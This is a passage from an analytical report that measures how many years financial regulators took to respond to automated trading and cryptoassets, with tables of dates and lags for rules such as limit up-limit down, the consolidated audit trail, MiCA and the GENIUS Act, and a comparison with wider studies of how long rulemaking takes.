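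The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) reports that exchanges cancelled fewer trades during the pilot than before. SEC economists found evidence that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the halts had, although the result depended on the statistical method. The pilot also exposed a problem with the opening bands, which were twice as wide for the first fifteen minutes of the day and then narrowed suddenly. More than a fifth of all limit hits came in the next five minutes. A group of large trading firms and fund managers said the narrowing hindered the recovery on 24 August 2015, when prices plunged at the opening. The exchanges first changed how trading restarts after a pause, and in 2019 dropped the wider opening bands.

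### Exchanges' own systems

Regulation SCI ("systems compliance and integrity") deals with failures at the exchanges themselves. The SEC had run a voluntary programme on their technology since 1989. Davis Polk's *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure* explains that the regulation made the programme's practices mandatory and extended them to clearing agencies, providers of market data and some private trading systems.

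The SEC proposed Regulation SCI in March 2013, according to the Securities Law Blog's *Regulation SCI*, and adopted it on 19 November 2014. Firms had to comply from 3 November 2015 but had another year to join industry-wide tests, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*. The flash crash of May 2010 was one of several failures behind the regulation, so the nearly three years before the proposal were not all spent on the lessons of that crash.

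### The audit trail

To reconstruct the crash, SEC and CFTC staff had to combine records that different markets kept in different forms. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes the collection of trading data as neither standardised nor fully automated. The agencies published their final report almost five months after the crash.

On 26 May 2010, eight days after FINRA filed its proposal for halts, the SEC proposed a single database to record every order from its arrival to its completion or cancellation. This consolidated audit trail is by far the slowest of the measures that took effect:

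| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | The SEC orders the exchanges and FINRA to design the database together |
| September 2014 | They submit a plan |
| November 2016 | The SEC approves an amended plan, with reporting by exchanges due a year later |
| November 2018 | Exchanges start reporting |
| June 2020 | Brokers start reporting, in phases |
| July 2024 | The exchanges and FINRA tell the SEC that the system is fully in place |

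The Consolidated Audit Trail database handles far more data than its designers planned for. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the total reached 154 trillion by 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The SEC had estimated annual running costs at $55.8 million, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

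The SEC has also removed much of what would have made the database unique. Exemptions from 2020 onwards let the exchanges and FINRA leave out customers' names, addresses and social security numbers, because of worries about privacy and theft. To identify a customer, investigators still use an electronic version of a questionnaire that brokers once filled in on blue paper. In April 2026, less than two years after the system was complete, the SEC asked for public comments for a comprehensive review of the database and the rules behind it.

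### Europe's later start

In October 2011, the European Commission proposed MiFID II, a revision of the EU's main law on securities markets. Article 17 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to test its algorithms, set limits that keep them from disrupting a market, and tell its regulator that it uses them. A firm that uses algorithms to make markets must also agree in writing with the exchange to keep quoting prices during set hours, which restored part of the duty that the old floor traders had. Detailed standards added a "kill" function, which cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

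The EU adopted the law in May 2014 with a start date of 3 January 2017, but in June 2016 it delayed the start by a year. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had to collect data from about 300 trading venues on some 15 million financial products, and neither its systems nor those of national regulators would be ready in time. The rules on algorithms in Article 17 hardly depended on that data, but they were delayed too because nearly all of the law had the same start date. In the meantime, firms had ESMA's guidelines on automated trading, which had applied since May 2012.

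### The rule that never came

In the United States, the CFTC tried to write comparable rules for futures. It asked the industry over 120 questions in 2013 and published a draft, Regulation Automated Trading or "Regulation AT", on 17 December 2015. The draft would have required certain firms to register even though they held no customers' money, and it listed the types of checks that firms, brokers and exchanges would have to apply to orders. It would also have let the CFTC demand, without a subpoena, a firm's source code, which trading firms regard as their most valuable secret. A revised draft in November 2016 reduced the levels of checks from three to two but did not end the opposition.

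By 2020 the CFTC had different commissioners, and on 25 June they voted three to two to withdraw the proposal, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). In a statement attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Heath Tarbert, then the chairman, argued that the draft would have "frozen in time" a list of controls from 2015, and that by Moore's law computing power should have grown at least tenfold since then. But he described the law as a doubling about every two years, which gives less than a fivefold increase in four and a half years. Faster computers also don't make a limit on order size obsolete. His objection is stronger for the methods firms use to test their programs, which do change.

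Commissioner Brian Quintenz made a better case for withdrawal, arguing that exchanges already had such controls because they lose business when markets are disorderly. The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 supports this, since it was the futures exchange's own safeguard. But Knight Capital also had a strong incentive to avoid a $460 million loss, and its controls failed. The CFTC replaced the draft with three broad principles for exchanges, adopted in December 2020, which put no new federal duties on trading firms.

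### Why some measures took weeks and others years

The trading halts needed no new law. US exchanges write rules for their members, with SEC approval, so SEC chairman Mary Schapiro could call the exchanges' leaders to a meeting and receive proposals within two weeks of the crash. The exchanges also had the equipment, because they already halted trading in individual stocks before important company news. Each could change its own software at modest cost, and all wanted investors to trust the market again.

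The SEC also relied on the exchanges for the audit trail, and in this case the arrangement caused delay. Competing exchanges had to agree on one design, choose a contractor and share the cost with brokers. They replaced the contractor in 2019. The firms paying for the system also had little reason to hurry, because it helps regulators more than it helps them.

The dispute over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) continued after the database was built. A federal appeals court struck down the SEC's method of sharing the costs in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025), and the SEC approved a revised method in March 2026. SIFMA, which lobbies for brokers and banks, wants the SEC to pay for the database from its own budget and eventually run it, according to *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control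 of the CAT*.

Building new data systems also slowed MiFID II. The price bands needed less new infrastructure because exchanges could calculate them from prices they already received. The market access rule fell between the two. The SEC wrote it alone under powers it already had, each broker paid for its own checks, and the draft was ready when the crash showed the need for it.

The CFTC proposed Regulation AT five and a half years after the crash, when the pressure to act had faded. The rule faced few technical obstacles, but it would have given the agency access to the source code of firms that had never registered with it.

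### Dates and lags

The table treats automated trading as widely used from January 2007, just after the NYSE automated. That date could be two years too early or too late, because Nasdaq's shares had already traded that way for years, while the NYSE's share of trading in its own stocks was still falling in 2009. Automated trading probably spread a little later in Europe, which would shorten the lag for MiFID II.

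The 2015 draft counts as Regulation AT's first formal proposal because the 2013 paper contained only questions. The audit trail's final text is the November 2016 plan. Using the July 2012 order instead would move more than four years from the drafting lag to the waiting lag and leave the total unchanged. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Wide use | First formal proposal | Final text | First announced start | Actual start | Full strength | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Regulatory lag |
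|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock halts | January 2007 | May 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | June 2010 | August 2011 | 3.3 years | 0.1 years | None | **3.4 years** |
| Market access rule | January 2007 | January 2010 | November 2010 | July 2011 | July 2011 | November 2011 | 3 years | 0.8 years | 0.7 years (no slippage for most of the rule) | **4.5 years** |
| Limit up-limit down | January 2007 | April 2011 | May 2012 | February 2013 | April 2013 | February 2014 (permanent from April 2019) | 4.3 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years (0.2 of slippage) | **6.3 years** |
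| Regulation SCI | January 2007 | March 2013 | November 2014 | November 2015 | November 2015 | November 2016 | 6.2 years | 1.7 years | 1 year (no slippage) | **8.8 years** |
| MiFID II, algorithmic trading | January 2007 | October 2011 | May 2014 | January 2017 | January 2018 | January 2018 | 4.8 years | 2.6 years | 3.7 years (1 of slippage) | **11 years** |
| Consolidated audit trail | January 2007 | May 2010 | November 2016 | November 2017 | November 2018 | July 2024 | 3.3 years | 6.5 years | 2 years (1 of slippage) | **11.8 years** |
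| Regulation AT | January 2007 | December 2015 | None: withdrawn June 2020 | None | Never | Never | 8.9 years | Abandoned after 4.5 years | Never began | **No rule** |

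## Cryptoassets and stablecoins

Cryptoassets are digital tokens such as bitcoin. Stablecoins are cryptoassets meant to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Bitcoin began on 3 January 2009. The EU's main law on cryptoassets, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), first applied in June 2024. The Basel Committee's standard for banks that own cryptoassets followed in January 2026, though few jurisdictions met that date. The American law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act, is due to start on 18 January 2027. These dates fall between 15 and 18 years after Bitcoin began.

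### Growth before the rules

In an ordinary payment, banks keep the record of who owns what. Cryptoassets use a blockchain instead, a shared record that many computers store and update by a common procedure. Bitcoin has no issuer and no assets behind it, so its price depends on demand alone. The issuer of a typical stablecoin gives out a token for each dollar it receives, invests the dollar in safe assets such as US Treasury bills, and promises to repay it. Traders use stablecoins to move between other cryptoassets without going through a bank each time. The largest stablecoin, Tether, dates from 2014.

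The table gives market values, meaning the price of each token times the number in existence. The figures up to 2025 are rounded because price-tracking sites differ in which tokens they count.

| Date | Step | All cryptoassets | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Bitcoin begins | None | None |
| December 2017 | Tether passes $1 billion | $600 billion | Just over $1 billion |
| June 2019 | Facebook announces Libra | $280 billion | $4 billion |
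| September 2020 | European Commission proposes MiCA | $340 billion | $20 billion |
| December 2022 | Basel Committee publishes its standard | $800 billion | $140 billion |
| June 2023 | EU publishes the final text of MiCA | $1.1 trillion | $130 billion |
| June 2024 | MiCA's stablecoin rules apply | $2.3 trillion | $160 billion |
| December 2024 | The rest of MiCA applies | $3.3 trillion | $200 billion |
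| July 2025 | GENIUS Act becomes law | $3.9 trillion | $260 billion |

Stablecoins grew eightfold between the MiCA proposal and the day its stablecoin rules took effect. Their total value reached $309.5 billion in July 2026, according to Stablecoin Insider's *The GENIUS Act July 18 Rulemaking Deadline Has Arrived* (2026), and Tether and its main rival, USDC, made up 83% of it. The cryptoasset market as a whole is much less steady. CoinLab's *Fed's Bowman* (2026) put it at $2.1 trillion in early December 2026, little more than half its value when the GENIUS Act passed.

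Some narrower rules came earlier. New York began licensing cryptoasset firms in 2015, when the whole market was worth about $4 billion, and Japan began registering exchanges in 2017, three years after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox collapsed. The EU applied its money-laundering rules to exchanges from 2020. A single state or country could therefore act within six to eight years of Bitcoin's start, although none of these measures was a full set of rules for a large economic bloc.

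### How Libra, TerraUSD and FTX affected MiCA

In January 2019 the EU's banking and securities authorities advised the Commission that EU financial law did not cover most cryptoassets. Work on the problem moved slowly until 18 June 2019, when Facebook, which had about 2.4 billion monthly users, announced Libra, a stablecoin whose value would follow a basket of major currencies. Governments feared that a private company could issue money on a scale that weakened central banks' control. France's finance minister said in September that France would not allow Libra in Europe, and in December EU ministers and the Commission declared that no global stablecoin should operate in the EU until they had dealt with the risks. The Commission opened a consultation that month and proposed MiCA nine months later.

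Libra also shaped MiCA's rules. An issuer whose token is pegged to a basket of assets, or to a currency from outside the EU, must stop issuing it if its use for payments within a single currency area averages more than one million transactions and €200 million a day. Facebook's project never launched and sold its assets in January 2022, more than a year before MiCA became law.

TerraUSD, a stablecoin without a reserve of dollars, collapsed in May 2022. Its holders could exchange one TerraUSD for one dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna. If TerraUSD fell to 95 cents, a trader could buy it, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna and make five cents by selling the Luna. This buying was supposed to push the price of TerraUSD back up. But each swap created new Luna. When holders rushed to leave, the supply of Luna soared, its price fell towards zero, and holders could no longer sell the Luna they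 received for a dollar. The two tokens lost more than $40 billion of value.

EU negotiators agreed on MiCA seven weeks later. Under the final text, the stablecoin rules explicitly apply however an issuer keeps a token's value steady. Because the rules also require a reserve or repayment at face value, an issuer could not lawfully offer a token like TerraUSD to the public in the EU.

FTX, a large exchange based in the Bahamas, failed in November 2022, after negotiators had settled MiCA's text. It had lent customers' assets to a sister trading firm, and about $8 billion was missing. MiCA already barred exchanges from using customers' assets for themselves, so the collapse changed little in the law, though it probably made the law easier to argue for. The vote still slipped to April 2023 while translators worked on the text. Parliament passed it by 517 votes to 38.

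### What MiCA requires, and from when

MiCA entered into force on 29 June 2023, and its stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024. The issuer of a token tied to a single currency must be a bank or a licensed e-money firm, must repay holders at face value on demand and must keep at least 30% of the money it receives for the tokens in bank deposits. The rest of the law, which covers exchanges, custodians and other service providers, applied from 30 December 2024. A firm authorised by one member state can serve customers throughout the EU.

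The deposit rule illustrates a problem with the delay between agreeing a text and applying it. In March 2023, after negotiators had finished but before the final vote, USDC fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserve was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. Treasury bills would have been safer, but lawmakers kept the rule, and Tether later gave it as a reason for not seeking authorisation.

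Firms that operated legally before 30 December 2024 could continue without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026, though each country could shorten this period. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany twelve and France the full eighteen. Regulators also enforced the stablecoin rules gradually. Large exchanges kept offering Tether to European customers for months after those rules took effect in June 2024, and Binance, the largest, did not end trading in it there until March 2025.

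### The Basel Committee's standard for banks

The Basel Committee sorts cryptoassets into two groups, and banks must keep checking that each asset is in the right one. Group 1 contains traditional assets in token form, such as a bond recorded on a blockchain, and stablecoins that pass strict tests. Its capital requirements are close to those for the underlying assets. Group 2 contains everything else, including bitcoin. Most Group 2 assets carry a risk weight of 1,250%, which, at the minimum capital ratio of 8%, means a bank must fund the whole holding with capital. A bank's Group 2 holdings should stay below 1% of its highest-quality capital and may never exceed 2%.

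The Basel Committee consulted on its cryptoasset standard in June 2021 and June 2022 and published it in December 2022, with a start date of January 2025. It consulted again, on targeted revisions, in December 2023. In 2024 the Committee's oversight body moved the start to 1 January 2026 so that all members could apply the standard fully and consistently (riskcompliance.biz, *Basel III implementation and update on cryptoasset standard*, 2024). The Committee's *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2024) then clarified the tests a stablecoin must pass to reach Group 1.

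Most stablecoins still fail the standard's conditions because they run on networks that anyone can join, such as Ethereum, and the Committee judged that banks could not yet control the risks of such networks. Under the standard, an American bank that owned $100 million of a stablecoin backed entirely by Treasury bills would need $100 million of capital. If it owned the Treasury bills directly, it would need none for credit risk. The difference is hard to justify by the chance of loss alone, although the bank could lose money through a flaw in the network or fraud by the issuer.

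Industry groups asked the Committee during 2025 to pause and revise the standard, according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*. In November 2025, six weeks before the standard's start date, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of it because of "recent cryptoasset market developments". It did not name these developments, but the most likely are the growth of stablecoins and the passage of the GENIUS Act four months earlier. The Basel Committee reported that its oversight body endorsed the review on 9 March 2026 and promised updates later in the year.

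The Committee has not yet decided on any revision or published a list of the parts under review. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it was still examining the standard and would give its next update in the first quarter of 2027, the news site FinWave Japan (2026) reported.

Members have responded to the start date differently. Hong Kong and Canada applied their versions around the beginning of 2026, while Singapore postponed its rules until 2027 at the earliest. The EU's 2024 bank-capital law includes a simpler, temporary version that gives bitcoin and similar assets a 1,250% risk weight and limits a bank's exposure to them to 1% of its highest-quality capital. Neither the United States nor Britain had a rule in force on the agreed date. A jurisdiction that has not yet started has good reason to wait for the review, because it might otherwise have to write its rules twice.

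### The GENIUS Act and its missed deadline

In November 2021 the US Treasury and financial regulators urged Congress to legislate on stablecoins promptly. The GENIUS Act became law more than three and a half years later, on 18 July 2025. It allows only approved issuers to issue payment stablecoins in the United States. They must back each token fully with cash, Treasury bills or similar assets, and may not pay interest to holders.

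The GENIUS Act left much of the detail to five federal agencies and gave them one year to write it. The Act takes effect 18 months after it became law or 120 days after the main federal regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act Passes in US Congress* (2025) estimated a start in November 2026, which is when the Act would take effect if the agencies finish on time.

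US regulators did not finish the stablecoin rules required by the GENIUS Act by the deadline of 18 July 2026, and the public could still comment on some drafts until late August, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026). The credit union regulator had proposed rules in February 2026 and the OCC in March, and in April the Treasury proposed how to judge state regimes, according to Morgan Lewis' *GENIUS Act Implementation* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not seek comments on its own rules until 24 September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act*.

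The OCC was the first regulator to finish its rule, in October 2026, 15 months after the GENIUS Act passed. The rule covers reserves, repayment, capital and supervision, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule with the Treasury (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The Act takes effect 120 days after regulators issue final rules or on 18 January 2027, whichever comes first. Since 120 days from the OCC's rule would run into February 2027, the January date applies. In early December, Michelle Bowman told House lawmakers that the Federal Reserve would struggle to finish its rules by then, CoinLab reported.

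Law360's *Tips For Issuers Left In Lurch Without Genius Act Final Rules* notes that federal agencies often miss statutory deadlines. Here the delay moved the start by only about two months, because the Act sets a latest possible date, but it left issuers less time to prepare. Issuers under the OCC have about 90 days between the final rule and the start, and those under the Federal Reserve may have to apply for approval before they know the requirements. Regulators can excuse applicants for up to a year if their applications are still pending on the start date.

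The GENIUS Act covers only stablecoins. A wider bill on cryptoasset markets, the CLARITY Act, lost a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 and remains pending, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

### Three starting dates, three lags

The end dates above are firm, but the length of the lag depends heavily on the starting point. The table shows the years from three possible ones to the day each rule applied or is due to apply.

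| Count from | MiCA, stablecoins (June 2024) | MiCA, other services (December 2024) | Basel standard (January 2026) | GENIUS Act (January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's start, January 2009 | 15.5 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Tether passes $1 billion, December 2017 | 6.5 | 7 | 8 | 9.1 |
| Libra plan, June 2019 | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Measuring from Bitcoin instead of Libra roughly triples the EU's lag on stablecoins, but the EU remains about two and a half years ahead of the United States in every row.

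January 2009, when Bitcoin launched, is the most precise starting date for measuring the regulatory lag, but the least suitable. Bitcoin had no market price until 2010, and no stablecoin existed for several years after that, so counting from 2009 overstates the lag by including time when almost nobody used the technology. Counting from June 2019, when Libra was announced, understates it. Libra never launched, so this count measures how fast governments reacted to a plan that alarmed them.

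December 2017 fits the definition of wide use best. Tether passed $1 billion that month, and bitcoin's price peaked after a year when millions of people first bought cryptoassets. A reader who thinks stablecoins mattered only once they spread beyond a small circle of traders could count from mid-2020 instead, which would cut the EU's stablecoin lag to four years.

None of these dates suits the Basel standard well, because banks have hardly taken up the practice it governs. In the Committee's 2022 survey of large banks, cryptoasset exposures were about €9.4 billion, or 0.01% of total exposures. On a strict reading, the standard came before wide use and so had no lag. Banks may have held back partly because they expected strict rules.

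### Dates and lags

The rows below count from December 2017. The Basel Committee's December 2019 paper on cryptoassets asked for views on how to design a standard, so the June 2021 consultation counts as its first formal proposal. The Basel row uses the Committee's text and agreed start date because many members have no final rule. For the GENIUS Act, the first formal proposal is the February 2025 bill, and full strength comes in July 2028, when exchanges must stop selling stablecoins from unapproved issuers. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

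| | Wide use | First formal proposal | Final text | First announced start | Actual start | Full strength | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCA, stablecoins | December 2017 | September 2020 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 1.1 years (no slippage) | **6.5 years** |
| MiCA, other services | December 2017 | September 2020 | June 2023 | December 2024 | December 2024 | July 2026 | 2.8 years | 2.7 years | 1.6 years (no slippage) | **7 years** |
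| Basel standard | December 2017 | June 2021 | December 2022 | January 2025 | January 2026, in some jurisdictions | Unknown: under review | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 3 years (1 of slippage) | **8 years** |
| GENIUS Act | December 2017 | February 2025 | July 2025 | January 2027 at the latest | Due January 2027 | July 2028 | 7.1 years | 0.5 years | 1.5 years (no slippage) | **9.1 years**, if the date holds |
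| US, other cryptoassets | December 2017 | May 2025 (bill pending) | None by early December 2026 | None | Not started | Unknown | 7.5 years | 1.5 years so far | Not begun | **About 9 years so far** |

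## The typical lag across the five cases

The median regulatory lag across the five cases is 9.5 years, based on 17 rules and pieces of guidance that had taken effect by early December 2026. Those 17 had lags of 3 to 20 years, and another six are unfinished. The table lists all 23, with a separate row for each jurisdiction that wrote its own version. Lags are in years, and a plus sign marks one that is still growing.

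| Rule or guidance | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Of which slippage | Regulatory lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | | | | | |
| Validation guidance, national banks | – | – | – | – | 3 |
| Single-stock trading halts | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Market access rule | 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Limit up-limit down | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| MiCA, stablecoins | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.5 |
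| MiCA, other services | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0 | 7 |
| Basel standard on cryptoassets | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Regulation SCI | 6.2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Basel II, EU | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Basel III, 2010 package, EU | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Basel III, 2010 package, US | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| MiFID II, algorithmic trading | 4.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1 | 11 |
| Consolidated audit trail | 3.3 | 6.5 | 2 | 1 | 11.8 |
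| Model risk guidance, Federal Reserve and OCC | – | – | – | – | 14 |
| Basel II, US | 2 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 3 | 16.8 |
| Basel III, 2017 package, EU | 7 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 17 |
| Model risk guidance, FDIC | – | – | – | – | 20 |
| **Unfinished** | | | | | |
| US guidance for banks on generative AI | – | – | – | – | Up to 4, and growing |
| GENIUS Act | 7.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.1 if the date holds |
| US law on other cryptoassets | 7.5 | 1.5+ | – | – | 9+ |
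| Basel III, 2017 package, UK | 7 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 1 | 19 if the date holds |
| Basel III, 2017 package, US | 7 | 12+ | – | – | 19+ |
| Regulation AT (withdrawn) | 8.9 | 4.5+ | – | – | Almost 20, with no rule |

US regulators published no drafts of their model risk guidance, so those rows have only a total. The medians for the separate stages therefore cover fewer rules.

| | Recognition lag | Drafting lag | Waiting lag | Slippage | Regulatory lag |
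|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, rules in effect | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | **9.5** |
| Range, rules in effect | 2–7 | 0.1–9.5 | 0–6.3 | 0–3 | 3–20 |
| Median with unfinished rules | 4.8 | 2.7–3.5 | 1 | 0 | **9.5** |
| Range with unfinished rules | 2–8.9 | 0.1 to more than 12 | 0–6.3 | 0–3 | 3 to 20 or more |

The median regulatory lag is 9.5 years with or without the unfinished rules, and it will stay there however long they take, provided the GENIUS Act starts on time. Counting the unfinished rules at their current ages raises the average from 9.8 years to 10.7, and the average will keep rising.

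Five of the 14 finished rules with a public timetable started later than first announced. This count understates slippage because the EU and UK rows leave out delays against the Basel Committee's own dates. For the output floor, those delays were three years in the EU and five in the UK.

### How far to trust the median

The five cases are not a random sample of financial rules, and several are well known because they were late. The 23 rows aren't independent either, since the EU and US versions of a Basel standard share a proposal. A margin of error calculated from them would therefore be meaningless.

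The median also depends on the assumed dates of wide use and on how the rows are weighted. If every technology came into wide use two years later than assumed, the median for finished rules would be 7.5 years, and if two years earlier, 11.5. Each row counts equally, so automated trading counts seven times and Basel II twice. Taking the median within each case first, and leaving out the open question of generative AI, gives 8 years for cryptoassets, 8.8 for automated trading, 13.2 for Basel II, 14 for model risk and 17 for Basel III. The median of those five is about 13 years. A decade is a reasonable round figure, but anything from 7 to 13 years is defensible.

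### What wider studies measured

Researchers have timed much larger sets of rules, though none of the studies below starts from wide use.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is one of the most detailed studies of how long rules take to write. GAO picked 16 significant rules at random from those that eight offices in four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took just over four years on average from the start of work to the final text, and the slowest, on the labelling of prescription drugs, took almost 14. The average was just over one year at the SEC, just over three at the transport department, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. GAO warned that the 16 rules did not represent all agencies, and it had to rely on the agencies' own estimates of when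 work began.

GAO found that the agencies spent an average of about 2.6 years on a rule before proposing it and 1.6 years afterwards. Some of the recognition lag in the table above, which looks like inattention, was therefore probably work that the public could not see.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the claim that American rulemaking has "ossified" since the mid-1970s under pressure from courts, Congress and the White House. They collected every rule that the US Department of the Interior put through notice and comment from 1950 to 1990, and compared those proposed before 1976 with later ones:

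| | Proposed 1950–75 | Proposed 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within one year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Share of proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |

Rulemaking had clearly slowed. But about 90% of the later rules were final within two years, fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more, and the department was issuing over 50% more rules a year than before. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification was fairly weak. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that their data did not contradict the thesis and questioned their choice of department and period. The objection to the department has some force for finance, because a well-funded industry rarely opposes a rule on wildlife refuges. Yackee and Yackee also left out withdrawn proposals, so their timings would not have included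 a case like Regulation AT.

Evidence on other agencies is just as mixed. Johnson found in *Ossification's Demise?* that the EPA generally finished rules within 1.5 to 2 years, and that rules facing the strictest procedures took little longer. Johnson adds that the EPA may have looked quick because it avoided making rules on the most contentious subjects. A 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found barely any link between White House review and the time a rule took.

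Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, analysed more than 20 years of federal data on rules with a large economic effect in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). It reported that these rules took 2.4 years on average, but those finished in 2015 took 3.4 and those finished in 2016 took 3.8. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains that the count starts when a rule first appears on the government's agenda, and that rules with an early request for comments took over four years. Agencies tend to finish more rules when a presidency is ending, which may have cleared out some old drafts and raised the 2016 figure. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of only 13 months and attributes the worst delays to a few agencies, such as the workplace safety regulator, whose four rules took a decade on average.

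For finance, the best evidence comes from the Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010. The law firm Davis Polk counted nearly 400 separate rules that the Act required, most with a deadline, and tracked how many were final:

| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Of these, rule final | All required rules final |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2011 | 200 | 51 (26%) | – |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 (38%) | 158 of 398 (40%) |
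| Between 2013 and 2016 | 280 | 153 (55%) | 208 of 398 (52%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 (77%) | 274 of 390 (70%) |

The figures appear in ThinkAdvisor's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report on Law's Key Elements* (2012), beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013), Dodd Frank Update's *Dodd-Frank by the numbers* and Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). Davis Polk counted late rules as done, so the share finished on time was lower. The median rule became final between three and six years after the Act, and in July 2016 a fifth of the rules had still not been proposed. Agencies under the same statute moved at very different speeds. When Dodd Frank Update published its count, the CFTC had finished 50 of its 60 rules and the SEC 42 of 95. Regulators also missed the GENIUS Act's 2026 deadline.

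The five cases look slow compared with most of this evidence. Nine of the 14 finished rules with a known drafting lag took more than two years from proposal to final text, while about one in ten of Interior's later rules did.

### Which stage takes longest

Recognition was the longest stage for ten of those 14 rules, and drafting was the longest for the other four. The 14 lags add up to about 130 years, of which recognition took 43%, drafting 40% and waiting 17%. The four rules with the longest drafting were the consolidated audit trail and three capital rules about internal models.

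Drafting time varied most, from three weeks to nine and a half years. A crisis can shorten it greatly, as it did for the trading halts and for the emergency capital fixes of 2009, which took the Basel Committee six months. But drafting can still take years after a crisis, as with the audit trail, which the SEC proposed within three weeks of the flash crash and which reached its final text six and a half years later.

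The only three measures with a lag under five years were the OCC's validation bulletin, the trading halts and the market access rule. A single regulator could adopt each of them with powers it already had, and firms or exchanges could apply them mostly with equipment they already owned.

Simple cases can also have long lags. The longest finished lag was 20 years, for the FDIC's model risk guidance. The FDIC took six years to adopt a text that two other agencies had already written.

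### Whether guidance is faster

The three finished pieces of US guidance took 3, 14 and 20 years. Their median of 14 years was longer than the median of about 9 for the binding rules. Guidance goes through fewer stages, but an agency still has to decide to act, and nothing forces it to decide quickly.

Regulators can move much faster once that decision is made. In Europe, supervisors' guidelines on automated trading applied from May 2012, about five years after the technology came into wide use, while the binding rules in MiFID II took 11 years. In 2026, the OCC went from excluding generative AI to publishing a framework for its examiners in less than seven months.

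### Bank power and early lobbying

Mitchell (2021) argues in *The Power of Delay* that a country's financial structure affects how fast it applies Basel rules. Where companies borrow mostly from banks instead of raising money on capital markets, the economy depends on banks, so governments have to protect them even if no bank lobbies. Using data on Basel Committee members from 2011 to 2019, Mitchell finds that such countries were faster to adopt the parts of Basel III that suited their banks and slower to adopt the parts that didn't.

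Europe relies on banks much more than the United States does, so the five cases offer a rough test of Mitchell's argument. Basel II fits, because it lowered requirements for many large banks and the EU applied its advanced approaches six years before American banks could use them. The output floor doesn't fit, because it costs European banks far more than American ones, yet the EU has applied it since 2025 and the United States still has no final rule. Mitchell's argument may still partly hold, because the EU delayed the floor's most expensive effect, though not its start, by granting relief on loans to unrated companies until the end of 2032.

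In *Delay Determinants of European Banking Union Implementation*, Koetter, Krause and Tonzer (2017) measured how late each of the 28 EU countries was in writing three banking directives into national law, including the one that carried part of Basel III. They found little evidence that the structure of a country's banking sector explained the delays. Countries with more banks were slightly faster, with a typical difference in the number of banks corresponding to about two months on the Basel III directive. Existing regulation and the quality of institutions were better predictors. Countries with larger deposit insurance funds were quicker, and those where courts took longer to enforce a contract were slower on two of the directives.

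Their study doesn't refute Mitchell's. It covers fewer than 30 countries for each directive and mostly tests one factor at a time. The countries also had a legally binding deadline, and most of them depend heavily on banks, so there is little difference between them to detect. Koetter and colleagues suggest that banks may influence the directives earlier, while the EU is drafting them.

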